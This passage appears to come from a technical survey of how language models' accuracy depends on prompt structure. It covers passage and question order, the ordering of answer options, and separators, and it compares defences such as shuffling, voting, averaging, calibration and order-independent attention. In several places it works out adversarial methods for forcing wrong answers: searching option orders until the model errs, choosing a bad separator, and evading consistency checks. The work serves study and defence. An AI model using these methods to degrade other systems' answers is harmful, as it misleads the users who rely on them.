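The encoder-only models, which include BERT and RoBERTa, process the whole text in both directions. In both orders they scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so the difference of only 0.02 points between the orders does not show whether order matters for them.

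Flan-T5 provides better evidence. Its encoder processes the prompt in both directions, and a separate decoder then writes the answer. Flan-T5 was about as accurate as the decoder-only models in CQO order and lost only 2.3 points in QOC. The loss shrank from 3.5 points in the smallest version to 1.4 in the largest.

FalconMamba is a state-space model, which has no attention and instead compresses the text it has processed into a running summary. Its two versions lost about 18.5 points on average, so the effect seems to come from left-to-right processing in general. Dream is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked text over several rounds and can use tokens on both sides. It has 7 billion parameters and was the most accurate of the smaller models in the table. Its two versions changed by −0.4 and 1.5 points.

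These models differ in training as well as direction of processing, so the comparison doesn't isolate one cause. But among the competent models, those able to look ahead within the prompt all lost at most a few points, while those unable to do so all lost many. Familiarity alone is unlikely to explain this pattern.

### Cutting and restoring the connection

For the decoder-only models, Ok and Lee also kept the CQO order but stopped the option tokens from attending to the passage. Average accuracy fell from 69.3% to 42.5%, well below the 54.5% that the models scored with the passage last (QOC).

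The excess comes from the Qwen models. The Llama models lost 12.6 points on average and the Gemma models 11.5, close to what they lose in QOC, but the Qwen models lost about 40. Several Qwen models fell to the level of guessing even on SciQ, where they score highly in QOC. (The paper's main text gives a loss of 25 to 28 points for every family, which doesn't match its results by model.) The experiment supports the proposed mechanism for Llama and Gemma, but in Qwen the cut seems to have damaged something else as well.

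The reverse experiment used activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run of a model into another. The researchers ran each question in CQO order, saved the option states from the middle and later layers, and put them into the QOC run. QOC accuracy rose by 6.0 points on average, but the six Llama models lost about one point on average. On RACE-M, Qwen3-4B rose from 55.4% to 85.0%, close to its 86.8% in CQO order. Option states that contain the evidence can evidently correct the answer in some models, but not in every model family.

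Patching would make little sense as a defence because it requires access to the model's internal states and a complete run with the passage first. An operator who has done that run already has the better answer.

### Repeating the options or the whole prompt

A simpler repair is to print the options again after the passage, an order that Ok and Lee call QOCO. The model processes the second copy after the passage, so the option states can now contain evidence from it. Accuracy rose from 54.5% to 62.8%. All 21 models improved on average, but Llama-3.1-8B fell from 91.8% to 86.9% on SciQ.

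Repeating the options after the passage closed a little over half of the gap between the two orders, leaving 6.5 points. If the only problem were that the options' internal states lacked information from the passage, a second copy should have closed more of the gap. The rest may remain because the question still came before the passage, because the first copy of the options interfered with the second, or because the layout was rare in the models' training data. Placing the options only after the passage could help separate these causes, but the paper does not include that experiment.

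Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, repeated the entire prompt, which lets every token in the second copy draw on everything in the first. They tested seven commercial and open models without reasoning, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Repetition significantly improved results in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and significantly worsened none, using a lenient 10% threshold for significance. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help, so extra length alone doesn't explain the gains.

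Their multiple-choice tests put the question before the options in one layout and after them in the other. Repetition helped more when the options came first, as one would expect if it works by letting the model process the options after seeing the question. They did not test how the position of a passage affects the results. As a defence, repeating the whole prompt has the advantage over QOCO that the software does not have to work out which part contains the options.

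The disadvantage of repeating a whole prompt is that it doubles the memory needed for the model's intermediate results and quadruples the attention calculations. *PARTREP* (Widjaja, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reduces both by repeating only the tokens that are hardest for the model to predict. A small trained component picks these tokens, and the language model itself is unchanged. On seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 66.9% without repetition, 68.5% with full repetition and 68.3% with 15% of the tokens repeated. Across the paper's experiments, partial repetition used 59.4% of the memory and 79.0% of the prompt-processing computation that full repetition used.

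These benchmarks show that partial repetition preserves a small general gain, but they did not compare passage orders, so they do not show that it repairs QOC. The selection rule might also help an attacker, who could probably fill a document with unusual words to get more of it repeated in place of other parts of the prompt.

### Reasoning before the answer

The tokens a model generates when it writes out its reasoning come after the whole prompt, so they can draw on both the options and the passage. When Ok and Lee added "Let's think step by step" to their prompts, the difference between the orders fell from 14.72 to 7.47 points.

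This figure is hard to interpret because they scored the two kinds of run differently. Without reasoning, they compared the probabilities of the four letters. With reasoning, they extracted the chosen letter from the model's text. Accuracy fell in both orders, from 69.3% to 58.1% in CQO and from 54.5% to 50.6% in QOC. The difference shrank because CQO lost more, not because the worst-template score rose. The paper also lists a maximum of 16 output tokens for all its experiments. If that limit applied here, the models had almost no room to reason.

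The experiment with Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a commercial model from Google, gives clearer evidence. Ok and Lee turned off its built-in thinking mode and took the answer from its written reply, both with and without the step-by-step instruction.

| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | CQO (%) | QOC (%) | No passage (%) | Difference between orders (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 87.35 | 75.50 | 66.43 | 11.84 |
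| Step-by-step reasoning | 92.90 | 90.93 | 72.89 | 1.97 |

Reasoning raised accuracy in both orders and removed 83% of the difference between them. On RACE-H, the difference fell from 18.1 points to 2.5. The effect also appears in the direct answers, so it does not depend on comparing letter probabilities, the scoring method that Hua and colleagues criticised.

Leviathan and colleagues found a similar pattern. When they asked models to reason step by step, repeating the prompt improved results in only five of 28 tests and worsened them in one. They point out that reasoning often begins by restating parts of the request, so the model may already be repeating them without being told to.

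A reasoning model is therefore probably much less exposed to this attack on short passages. An operator who turns reasoning off to save time or money loses that protection. This conclusion doesn't extend to long inputs, since reasoning models still depended heavily on order when they had to count 2,000 items.

### Open questions and retrieved documents

The effect also occurs without answer options. Ok and Lee gave ten models 5,928 questions from SQuAD 2.0, a test in which the answer is a short phrase from a passage. They scored each reply from 0 to 100 with F1, which measures how much its words overlap with those of the correct answer. The models averaged 61.2 with the passage first and 49.5 with the question first.

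With no passage, the models scored 17.3, so a passage after the question still provided about three-quarters of the benefit of one before it. Gemini's direct answers also improved by nine points when a passage followed the options. Despite the multiple-choice results, then, models can use evidence placed after the question, but they use it less well than evidence placed before it, and the size of the difference depends on the task.

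Another experiment imitated retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and pastes the results into the prompt. Each prompt contained the passage with the answer and four others that shared words with the question but did not answer it. The ten models averaged 39.9 with the question after the passages and 24.7 with the question before them, a difference of 15.14 points. The difference ranged from 3 points for Qwen2.5-7B to 33 for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

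The four extra passages lowered the score more than the question's position did. The drop was about 21 points with the question last and 25 with the question first. An attacker who can add misleading documents would therefore gain more than one who can only move the question, although adding documents changes the prompt's content as well as its structure.

Older models also generally did better with the passage first. Shaier, Hunter and Wense (2024), in *It Is Not About What You Say*, found an average difference of 13.5 points in models including GPT-2 and Llama-2, though the question-first order was slightly better in two cases. The better order can also depend on model size. On *Ref-Long* (2025), a benchmark for finding references in long collections of documents, Llama-3.1-8B did better with the question after the documents, while Llama-3.1-70B did better with it before them.

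There is also a theoretical reason to put some information first. *Trace as State* (Zou and Tang, 2026) analyses tasks in which a processor reads a sequence once and must apply it to a starting condition. Suppose a board has eight squares and each instruction specifies where a piece on any given square moves next. A reader who knows the starting square need only remember the current square, which takes 3 bits. A reader who learns the starting square at the end must remember where a piece from each of the eight squares would have finished, which takes 8 × 3 = 24 bits. In general, if a square takes b bits to record, a reader needs b bits when the starting square comes first and may need b × 2ᵇ bits when it comes last.

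This is a worst case for an idealised processor, whereas a language model's attention can return to earlier tokens, so Zou and Tang treat it as a guide to what might work. They ran each problem five times, collected the model's reasoning, and gave it back to the model with the long source text. Placing the reasoning before the text worked better than placing it after in 26 of 27 comparisons. On one task about links in a graph, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview solved 29.2% of problems at the first attempt, 43.0% with its earlier reasoning placed after the text, and 81.8% with the reasoning placed before the text.

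They still kept the question at the end of every prompt, because models may not behave as intended if it is placed elsewhere. Their results therefore do not contradict those of Ok and Lee. Notes on what to look for can help when they come before a long text, but the question itself usually works better after it.

An operator who controls the template can check that the chosen model performs better with the question last, then put it there. Running both orders and comparing the answers would reveal many of the errors, but it would require an extra call, and the answer from that call is usually worse.

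### What training might change

The formula limits only the option states. The model predicts the answer from a later state, h_A = f(Q, O, C), which can draw on all three inputs. Ok and Lee acknowledge that a sufficiently good final step could make up for option states that lack evidence. Training might therefore teach a decoder-only model to use a passage placed after the question, either at that step or while it processes the passage, but Ok and Lee do not test such training.

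The other studies of repetition and placement do not test it either. Leviathan and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on repeated prompts but do not try it. Zou and Tang, like Widjaja and colleagues, cite Ok and Lee but do not change the language model's weights. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Analyze NLP Classification Tasks* (2024) offers a small hint. It examined a Llama-2 model fine-tuned for multiple-choice reading comprehension and found that reversing the passage and question did not change how much each influenced the model's output. That would fit with a model that has learned to use a late passage, but the QOC results above show that influence is not the same as accuracy.

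Another option is to change the model's attention. In *Segment-Based Attention Masking for GPTs*, Katz, Ringel and colleagues (2024) used two-way attention within the prompt, so that tokens could draw on later ones, and causal attention while the model wrote its answer. They fine-tuned seven models on 170,000 examples with each kind of attention. Two-way attention raised average accuracy on eight reasoning benchmarks by 0.8 to 6.0 points, but the models had to be trained to use it. When the researchers switched it on in Llama-3.2 models fine-tuned with causal attention, accuracy fell to zero in the 1-billion-parameter version and to 5.5% in the 3-billion-parameter version.

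Katz and colleagues did not compare CQO with QOC, so we don't know whether their method removes this dependence. It should at least let options draw on a later passage in the same message. But it treats the operator's system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) and the user's message as separate blocks, and tokens in the first block still cannot draw on the second. If an operator put a question in the system prompt and the user supplied the document, the question's states would contain nothing from the document. Four of the seven models also did worse on HellaSwag, the benchmark with the longest prompts, so the method may work less well on long documents.

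Other attempts to change attention offer limited guidance. *Order Independence With Finetuning* (2025) trains models on prompts that conceal the order of the answer options but does not address where the passage goes. *Project Ariadne* (2026), which trains models to plan chemical syntheses, found no overall benefit from two-way attention within the prompt and kept causal attention.

A direct test would take fairly little compute. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on passage-first prompts and another on the same questions in both orders, a simple case of multi-template fine-tuning, then test both on unfamiliar datasets. If QOC accuracy rose close to CQO accuracy in the second copy only, and CQO accuracy did not fall, the weakness would be largely due to training. If a large difference remained after thorough training, causal attention would look like a practical limit.

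The result would matter most when users write the whole message, because someone who asks a question and then pastes in a document unintentionally uses the weaker order. Software could move the question to the end, but it would first have to identify the question correctly.

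## The order of answer options, and checking answers across orders

The ferry question in the previous section had four arrival times as options. Four options have 24 possible orders (4 × 3 × 2 × 1), and a model that can work out the arrival time should choose 10:15 in all of them. In *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model with Embarrassingly Simple Permutations*, Zong, Yu and colleagues (2024) tried one order after another until the model gave a wrong answer, and counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in every order. The resulting score is the model's accuracy when an attacker can choose a different order for each question.

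The paper tested 11 language models, most of them from 2023, on five multiple-choice tests. Every model lost accuracy on every test. The table shows the scores of six of the models on MMLU, in per cent. The "average position" column is the mean of four scores from the paper, one with the correct answer always at A, one with it always at B, and so on.

| Model | Original order | Worst order for each question | Average position | Majority vote over 24 orders |
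|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 40.9 | 6.2 | 40.9 | 33.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 52.2 | 18.3 | 52.2 | 48.5 |
| Llama-2-70B | 64.7 | 33.2 | 64.4 | 65.4 |
| InternLM-20B | 59.1 | 29.5 | 58.9 | 60.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 31.7 | 2.5 | 25.0 | 4.4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 64.8 | 40.4 | 66.0 | not tested |

Most of the attacked scores in the study were below the level expected from guessing, but that comparison is too harsh, because a program that guessed afresh each time would almost never be right in all 24 orders. BoolQ is easier to interpret because it has only two options. Llama-2-7B answered 61.8% of the questions correctly in the original order, but only 8.2% correctly in both orders. On the 53.6% that make up the difference, it picked the same letter both times, which was right in the original order and wrong in the other.

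A preference for certain letters explains only part of the drop in accuracy. Llama-2-7B still scored 30.7% on MMLU when the correct answer was always at C, the model's worst position. It got 27.3% of the questions right in all four rotations, which move every option along by one place at a time and so put the correct answer in each position once. It got only 6.2% right in all 24 orders, so the arrangement of the wrong options must matter as well. In one of the paper's examples, a Llama model changed a correct answer to a wrong one when two wrong options swapped places and the correct one stayed where it was.

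The search takes few tries. On ARC-Challenge questions that the models first got right, it took an average of 8 orders for Llama-2-7B and 17 for Llama-2-70B. These averages seem to count 24 tries for any question where no order led to a wrong answer. If so, the successful searches took only about five tries each for either model. The attacker needs to know the correct answer, or at least which answer to steer the model away from, to tell when the search has succeeded.

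### Newer models

In *The Order Effect*, Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's closed models GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on five tasks, with each task's input in its original order and in one random order. They scored the models by F1, a classification measure from 0 to 1. In the random order, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.49 to 0.45 at picking the most relevant of several passages, and GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.56 to 0.51 at predicting which of two long answers people would prefer. On MMLU, GPT-4o stayed at 0.83 and GPT-4o mini fell from 0.76 to 0.73. Adding solved examples helped in some cases and made the drop larger in others.

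These drops are small because nobody searched for a bad order. Few gains offset them, which is odd because swapping one arbitrary order for another should help about as often as it hurts. Guan and colleagues suggest that the models may rely on familiar patterns, or on exact wording if the test data was in their training data, either of which would give the original order an unfair advantage.

An unchanged total can also hide many changed answers. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, put each question to four models in every rotation of the answer options and recorded each model's flip rate, the share of questions on which it did not choose the same option every time.

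| Model | MMLU accuracy (%) | MMLU flip rate (%) | ARC-Challenge accuracy (%) | ARC-Challenge flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8 | 20.3 | 95.8 | 6.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5 | 22.5 | 94.5 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3 | 31.2 | 89.4 | 14.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1 | 54.7 | 77.2 | 30.0 |

Models that are right more than 80% of the time still changed their answer on about a fifth of the MMLU questions. Asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason first cut its flip rate by 7.2 points and raised its accuracy by 7.3 points, but reasoning made no reliable difference to Llama's flip rate. All four models are small or inexpensive, so the strongest systems of 2026 may do better. But four rotations cover only a sixth of the possible orders, and testing the rest could raise the flip rate but not lower it.

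Decision models, which choose from a supplied list instead of writing text, are also sensitive to the order of options. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) compared two of them on three classification datasets, using only 30 examples from each. Reordering the choices changed the answer in 6% to 20% of comparisons for one model and 62% to 77% for the other. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) found that this sensitivity grows with the number of options and accumulates over a series of decisions.

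### Shuffling, voting and averaging

The simplest defence is to shuffle the options at random, which takes one extra line of code, and call the model once. If a model answers a question correctly in 18 of the 24 orders, an attacker who can choose the order can make it fail every time, but after a random shuffle it is right 75% of the time. Across a whole test, the expected score after shuffling is the average over all orders, and the "average position" column above is a good estimate of it. For Llama-2-70B that estimate is 64.4%, almost twice the attacked score, so shuffling would have recovered nearly all the lost accuracy.

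As with the list of reviews, shuffling stops the attacker from choosing the order but leaves the model just as sensitive to it. One answer in four to the example question is still wrong, and the user cannot tell which. Someone who can resubmit the question also gets a new shuffle each time, and has a 76% chance of getting at least one wrong answer in five attempts. The operator can prevent this by deriving the shuffle from a secret key and the text of the options, so that the same question always gets the same order.

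In a majority vote, the model answers the same question with the options in several orders, and the option it chooses most often is the final answer. For the example question, a vote over all 24 orders is right every time. If the model had been right in only 6 orders and had chosen the same wrong option in the other 18, the vote would be wrong every time, whereas a single shuffle would be right 25% of the time. Voting therefore helps on questions the model mostly gets right and hurts on those it mostly gets wrong. Zong and colleagues give this as the reason voting lowered Llama-2-7B's score and raised InternLM-20B's.

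They conclude that voting does not fully restore the original performance. But if the vote covers all 24 orders and breaks ties by a rule that ignores position, the attacker's choice of order has no effect on the result. Any remaining shortfall comes from the model's limited ability, not from the attack. Falcon-7B is the extreme case. Its average over the four positions is exactly 25%, so its score in the original order came from a strong preference for A, not knowledge. A model that always chose A would give every option six votes, and the tie-breaking rule would determine the answer.

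Averaging uses the model's probabilities and so keeps information that a vote throws away. For n options, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, use a formula that, with every order included, comes to

P̄(o | q) = (1 / n!) · Σ_π P(o | q, π)

Here q is the question, o is an option and π is one of the n! orders. P(o | q, π) is the probability that the model assigns to the letter beside o in that order. The system returns the option with the highest average.

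Suppose a question has two options, 10:15 (correct) and 10:35, and the model tends to favour whichever option is labelled A. When 10:15 is A, the model gives it a probability of 0.80. When 10:35 is A, the model gives 10:35 a probability of 0.55, which leaves 0.45 for 10:15. A vote across the two orders is tied at one each. The average probability for 10:15 is (0.80 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.625, so a system that averages returns the correct answer.

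Full averaging makes the output exactly independent of the order in which the options arrive. Whatever order an attacker submits, the program builds the same 24 prompts, gets the same 24 probabilities for each option, and so computes the same average. This holds only if the model returns the same probabilities whenever it receives the same prompt, which hosted models do not always do.

Running every order takes 24 calls for four options, 120 for five and more than 3.6 million for ten. Zheng and colleagues therefore also use the rotations alone, which take only one call per option. Each option still appears beside each letter once, but the exact guarantee no longer holds. With options numbered 1 to 4, rotating 1234 gives 2341, 3412 and 4123, while rotating 1243 gives 2431, 4312 and 3124. The 24 orders fall into six such groups, and an attacker can still choose the group. If the program sorts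 the options, for instance alphabetically, before rotating them, every submitted order produces the same four prompts, so the attacker can no longer choose the group.

### What disagreement reveals

A consistency check can also stop at two orders and flag any item on which the answers differ. The accuracy in each order sets a minimum for the number of flags. Let b be the share of items that the model gets right only in the first order, c the share it gets right only in the second, and d the share on which it gives two different wrong answers. Then

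difference in accuracy = b − c

disagreement = b + c + d

Neither c nor d can be negative, so b + c + d is at least b − c. By the same argument with the two orders swapped, it is also at least c − b. The number of items on which two orders disagree is therefore at least the difference between their numbers of correct answers.

The bound applies to any two versions of a prompt that pose the same task. Accuracy in CQO and QOC, the passage-first and question-first orders, differed by 14.72 points on average, so a check that compared the answers from the two orders would flag at least 14.72% of the items. It could flag up to 76.20%, because the model was right on 69.26% of items in one order and 54.54% in the other, and so must have been right in both on at least 23.80%.

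The bound is also useful in reverse, because an operator can count disagreements without knowing the correct answers. If two orders disagree on 3% of a system's traffic, an attacker who can choose between them for every question can lower its accuracy by at most 3 points. This limit doesn't cover orders outside the check. *Maya a1* (2026), a study of a decision model, found that two random orders exposed 77% of the unstable items with three options, 56% with five and 48% with twelve. Four orders exposed 92% with five options and 82% with twelve. The real coverage is probably lower with five or twelve options, because the study counted an item as unstable only if its answer changed within the five or six orders it tried.

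Agreement between orders does not prove that an answer is correct. A model that has firmly learned something false will choose the same wrong option in any position. In *Maya a1*, the base model was right on only 78.6% of the items whose answers never changed. An attacker can also try to beat a check that compares two fixed orders by looking for a question and an order that produce the same wrong answer both times. The second order should therefore be random. If 6 of the 24 orders lead to the same wrong answer and the attacker submits one of them, a second order drawn at random from the other 23 will miss the error about 22% of the time.

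The same base model was right on only 41.6% of the 245 items whose answers changed, so flagged items do deserve suspicion. Withholding every flagged answer would remove many errors, but about two in five of the withheld answers would be correct. That loss may be acceptable for a medical question but not for sorting email.

The system can make fewer calls by trying more orders only when the first two answers differ. If 15% of items are flagged and the system runs the other 22 orders for those items, the average is 2 + 0.15 × 22 = 5.3 calls per item. When one order is known to be better, as CQO is, the system should return the answer from that order and use the other only to detect disagreement. Whatever the rule, the system should record the disagreement, because otherwise the user sees a confident answer and cannot know that another order would have produced a different one.

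### Correcting the preference for a letter

Zheng and colleagues wanted the benefit of averaging without the extra calls. Their experiments suggested most models favour particular letters more than particular places in the list. They measured the imbalance as the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the positions of the correct answer. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, it was 5.5 points with the usual letters, 5.1 when the letters appeared in scrambled order beside the options, and 1.0 when the options had no letters. Telling the model that the options were in random order and to consider them fairly did not help (6.1 points). But removing the letters usually lowered accuracy in the models they tested, so they looked for another remedy.

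The PriDe method (short for "debiasing with prior estimation") assumes that the probability a model gives a letter is the product of a fixed bias towards that letter and the probability the model would give the option beside it without that bias.

P(letter | q, π) ∝ preference(letter) × belief(option beside the letter)

To estimate the preference, the program asks the model a question in every rotation and averages the logarithm of each letter's probability. Each option appears beside each letter once, so the model's beliefs about the options contribute equally to all the letters and only the preference remains. In the two-option example above, A had probabilities of 0.80 and 0.55 and B had 0.20 and 0.45, which gives a preference of 0.69 for A and 0.31 for B. Dividing by these numbers and rescaling gives 10:15 a probability of 0.64 in both orders, so the correction completely removes the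 effect of order in this example.

The method saves calls by estimating the model's average preference from a small sample, such as 5% of the questions, and applying that estimate to all the others. With four options, this takes 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15 calls per question. Zheng and colleagues found that the preference transferred reasonably well between subjects, with a slight loss of accuracy when the subjects were very different. The method needs the model's probabilities. These were unavailable for GPT-3.5-turbo, so the researchers sampled 100 answers per question instead, which cancels the saving in calls.

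PriDe barely protects against an attacker. When Zong and colleagues applied it before their search, Llama-2-13B's MMLU score under attack rose only from 18.3% to 19.3%. They point out that one fixed correction cannot account for preferences that change from question to question and from order to order. For example, if the model assigns a probability of 0.75 to a wrong option at A on another two-option question, dividing by the preferences above still leaves A ahead. Another correction they tried, which estimates the bias from a prompt with empty options such as "N/A", also failed.

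Hanna and Feng's results show why such a correction can look better than it is. When Llama-3.1-8B reasoned before answering, its accuracy rose by 6.5 points and its remaining errors were spread more evenly, reducing the imbalance between positions from 5.6 points to 0.8. But its flip rate, the share of questions on which it changed its answer when the options were reordered, fell only from 54.7% to 53.3%. An operator who monitored only the balance between letters would have missed this inconsistency.

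### Removing the order inside the model

*Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) introduces Set-Based Prompting, which changes how the model processes the options so that it receives no information about their order. The method needs one call to the model and no training.

A model gets information about order from two sources. One is the position number attached to each token. The other is the attention mask, which in an ordinary prompt lets the second option draw on the first but not the reverse. Here is a prompt with two options, counting each word as one token:

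```
Ordinary:   Arrival? 1 | ten 2, fifteen 3 | half 4, past 5, ten 6 | Answer: 7
Set-based:  Arrival? 1 | ten 2, fifteen 3 | half 2, past 3, ten 4 | Answer: 5
```

In the set-based version, both options start at position 2, and the text after them is numbered from the end of the longer option. The mask also stops the options from drawing on each other. Both can still draw on the question, and the final word can draw on everything.

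The proof that this works is short. Leaving out some details, attention computes the new state of token i as

outputᵢ = Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ · αᵢⱼ · W(xⱼ + pᵢⱼ)

where xⱼ is the current state of token j, pᵢⱼ encodes its position, Mᵢⱼ is 1 if token i may draw on token j and 0 if not, αᵢⱼ is the weight that token j receives, and W is a fixed matrix. This is a sum, so the order of its terms doesn't matter. The order of the options can enter only through M and p (the weights α depend on p too). Set-Based Prompting makes both the same for every order, so the output of each layer is the same, and therefore the model's answer is too.

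The guarantee comes with some loss of accuracy. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested eight models from the GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, they compared the method with two ordinary runs, one with the options reversed. For every model except Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method's accuracy was between the share of questions answered correctly in both runs and the share answered correctly in at least one. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored below that range. When they ran all 24 orders on MMLU, the method matched or beat the middle half of the orders for the Llama 2 models but was only as good as the worst order for Llama 3. Even that is better than the accuracy an attacker could force by choosing the worst order for each question, but it serves ordinary users poorly.

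The comparison also leaves out the accuracy lost by removing labels from the options. The options had to appear in quotation marks without letters or numbers, because a label such as "B" reveals the order and voids the guarantee. When the researchers put numbers back, accuracy improved in every condition.

They suggest that some of the loss comes from the unfamiliar input, which training could correct. *Order Independence With Finetuning* tested this on two versions of Llama-2-7B. The choice of training objective proved decisive. Raising the probability of the correct option alone made accuracy worse. The version that worked used the loss

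L = max(0, 1 − (p − n))

where p is the average log-probability per token of the correct option and n is that of the highest-scoring wrong one. The loss reaches zero only when the correct option leads by a margin of 1. After this training on MMLU questions, both models scored higher with Set-Based Prompting on CommonsenseQA, which they had not trained on, than the share of questions the untrained models got right in at least one of two ordinary orders. Some of that gain may simply reflect practice at multiple-choice questions. But models that had the same practice in the ordinary format did significantly worse when tested with Set-Based Prompting, so the format of the training clearly mattered.

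Only someone who runs the model can change its mask and positions, which rules out most users of commercial services. Hanna and Feng tried a rougher method that works without this access. They showed the model one option at a time, asked for a score from 0 to 100, and chose the option with the highest score. This keeps the order from affecting the scores, but it also prevents the model from comparing the options. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave so many equal scores that whether about a fifth of their MMLU answers were correct depended on how ties were broken.

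### When the order carries meaning

All of these methods assume that reordering the options doesn't change their meaning, but sometimes it does. "All of the above" makes no sense at the top of a list, and "both A and B" refers to different options after a shuffle. Hanna and Feng found an "all of the above" type of option in 78 of their 1,140 MMLU questions. Scoring options separately did 12 to 23 points worse on these questions than asking in the normal way, because "all of the above" is meaningless without the other options. A program can keep such an option last and reorder the other three, which reduces averaging over every order from 24 calls to 6. It must also update any letters that refer to other options.

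Continuous text is harder to protect. *Order Independence With Finetuning* split 20-sentence extracts from company reports into four blocks of five sentences and applied Set-Based Prompting to the blocks. The summaries were clearly worse than those from ordinary prompts, and the training that helped with multiple-choice questions did not improve them. A report's later paragraphs depend on its earlier ones, so hiding their order removes information the model needs.

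McIlroy-Young and colleagues hid an answer in one of ten documents and processed the documents in parallel groups of different sizes. A limited amount of grouping seemed to work best, because more parallel processing reduced the effect of the answer's position but also made the input less like the model's training data.

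## Punctuation, separators and answer formats

Changing the punctuation, spacing or capitals in a prompt leaves every word in its place, so the model loses no information. Its answer can still change. Here is a prompt with one solved example and one new question, separated by a hash sign:

```
Capital of Kenya? A: Lagos, B: Nairobi. Answer: B # Symbol for iron? A: Fe, B: Ir. Answer:
```

When Su and colleagues varied the separator between solved examples, GPT-4o's MMLU score moved by more than 45 points. Adding more examples did not reliably help. On a test that sorts bank customers' requests by topic, Llama-3.1-8B scored between 20% and 80%, depending on whether a space or a line break separated the examples.

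### Naming the separator

As a remedy, Su and colleagues recommend adding a line at the top of the prompt to tell the model which character separates the examples. They tried this with three models and three tests, and the average score over the 30 separators rose in all nine combinations. The table gives the results for MMLU and CommonsenseQA in per cent, with each cell showing the score without the extra line and then with it.

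| Model | Test | Mean | Worst separator | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 39.8 → 42.7 | 33.7 → 34.6 | 18.3 → 17.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 49.7 → 63.9 | 41.5 → 53.7 | 23.5 → 15.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | MMLU | 73.7 → 76.5 | 64.2 → 64.2 | 16.1 → 16.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CommonsenseQA | 29.9 → 57.8 | 22.3 → 28.0 | 29.1 → 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CommonsenseQA | 81.7 → 83.1 | 77.6 → 81.7 | 5.1 → 2.1 |
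| Llama-3.1-70B | CommonsenseQA | 52.2 → 77.8 | 35.0 → 64.2 | 40.0 → 17.9 |

The extra line is much better at raising the average score than at narrowing the spread between separators, which grew in four of the nine combinations. Llama-3.1-8B's average on CommonsenseQA nearly doubled, but its score rose 23 points with the best separator and only 6 with the worst. An attacker who could choose the separator could still limit the model's score to 28%.

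A more basic limit of the method as a defence is that an operator must know the separator to name it, and can then usually replace it with a better one. The line break and the exclamation mark did well across the open models, but GPT-4o scored below its average with both (67.1% and 61.0% respectively), so operators have to test separators on the model they will run.

Researchers only partly understand why one character matters so much. When Llama-3.1-8B had to look up a word in a list of pairs, its accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. The model's attention to the correct entry was 25% higher when line breaks separated the pairs than when spaces did. The line break was also the most common separator in one open training dataset, so its frequency in training data may contribute to the effect.

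### Subtracting the effect of a layout

Other remedies adjust the model's output rather than the prompt. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) compared several of them on the same eight open models, which had 1 to 9 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used the same 52 tasks throughout, 33 classification and 19 multiple-choice, on subjects such as logic, text comprehension and harassment detection. For each task, they measured the spread in results across ten formats that differed in capitals, separators, spacing and option numbering.

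The baseline was an ordinary prompt with two solved examples. A method beat the baseline on a model if its average spread over the 52 tasks was significantly lower.

| Method | Model calls per answer | Models with a lower spread | Accuracy compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch Calibration | 1 | 6 of 8 | Higher on all eight models |
| Template ensemble | 5 | 4 of 8 | Lower |
| Fine-tuning on varied formats | 1 | 1 of 8 | Much higher |

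Batch Calibration rests on the idea that a layout pushes the model towards the same answer on every item. It takes a batch of B prompts in the same format, averages the log-probability of each possible answer over the batch, and subtracts that average:

score(y) = log P(y | x) − (1/B) · Σᵢ log P(y | xᵢ)

The system returns the answer y with the highest score for the prompt x. This needs no training and almost no extra computing time, but it needs the model's probabilities and a fixed list of possible answers.

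Suppose a model must label four posts as abusive or harmless. Each post's score is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "abusive" to the probability of "harmless", so a positive score means "abusive". In a neutral layout, the two abusive posts score 2 and 1, and the two harmless ones score −1 and −2. Another layout adds 1.5 to every score, which gives 3.5, 2.5, 0.5 and −0.5, and the model now labels the third post abusive. Subtracting the average of these four scores, 1.5, restores the original scores and the correct labels.

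The calculation works because half of the posts are abusive. If one abusive post scores 2 and three harmless ones score −1, −3 and −4 in the neutral layout, the model labels all four correctly. Calibration subtracts the average, −1.5, which changes the scores to 3.5, 0.5, −1.5 and −2.5, so one harmless post is now labelled abusive. This happens because calibration corrects for the negative average as if it were a bias in the layout, when it actually reflects the rarity of abuse among these posts.

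Seleznyov and colleagues found this weakness when they rebuilt the tasks so that 90% of the items had the same correct answer. They ranked five methods, including a plain prompt as the baseline, by a measure that gives no credit for always choosing the most common answer. Batch Calibration's average rank worsened from 2.6 to 3.2, behind the plain prompt at 2.7. Deployed classifiers often look for rare things, such as abuse or fraud, so an operator would need a good estimate of how rare they are before using Batch Calibration.

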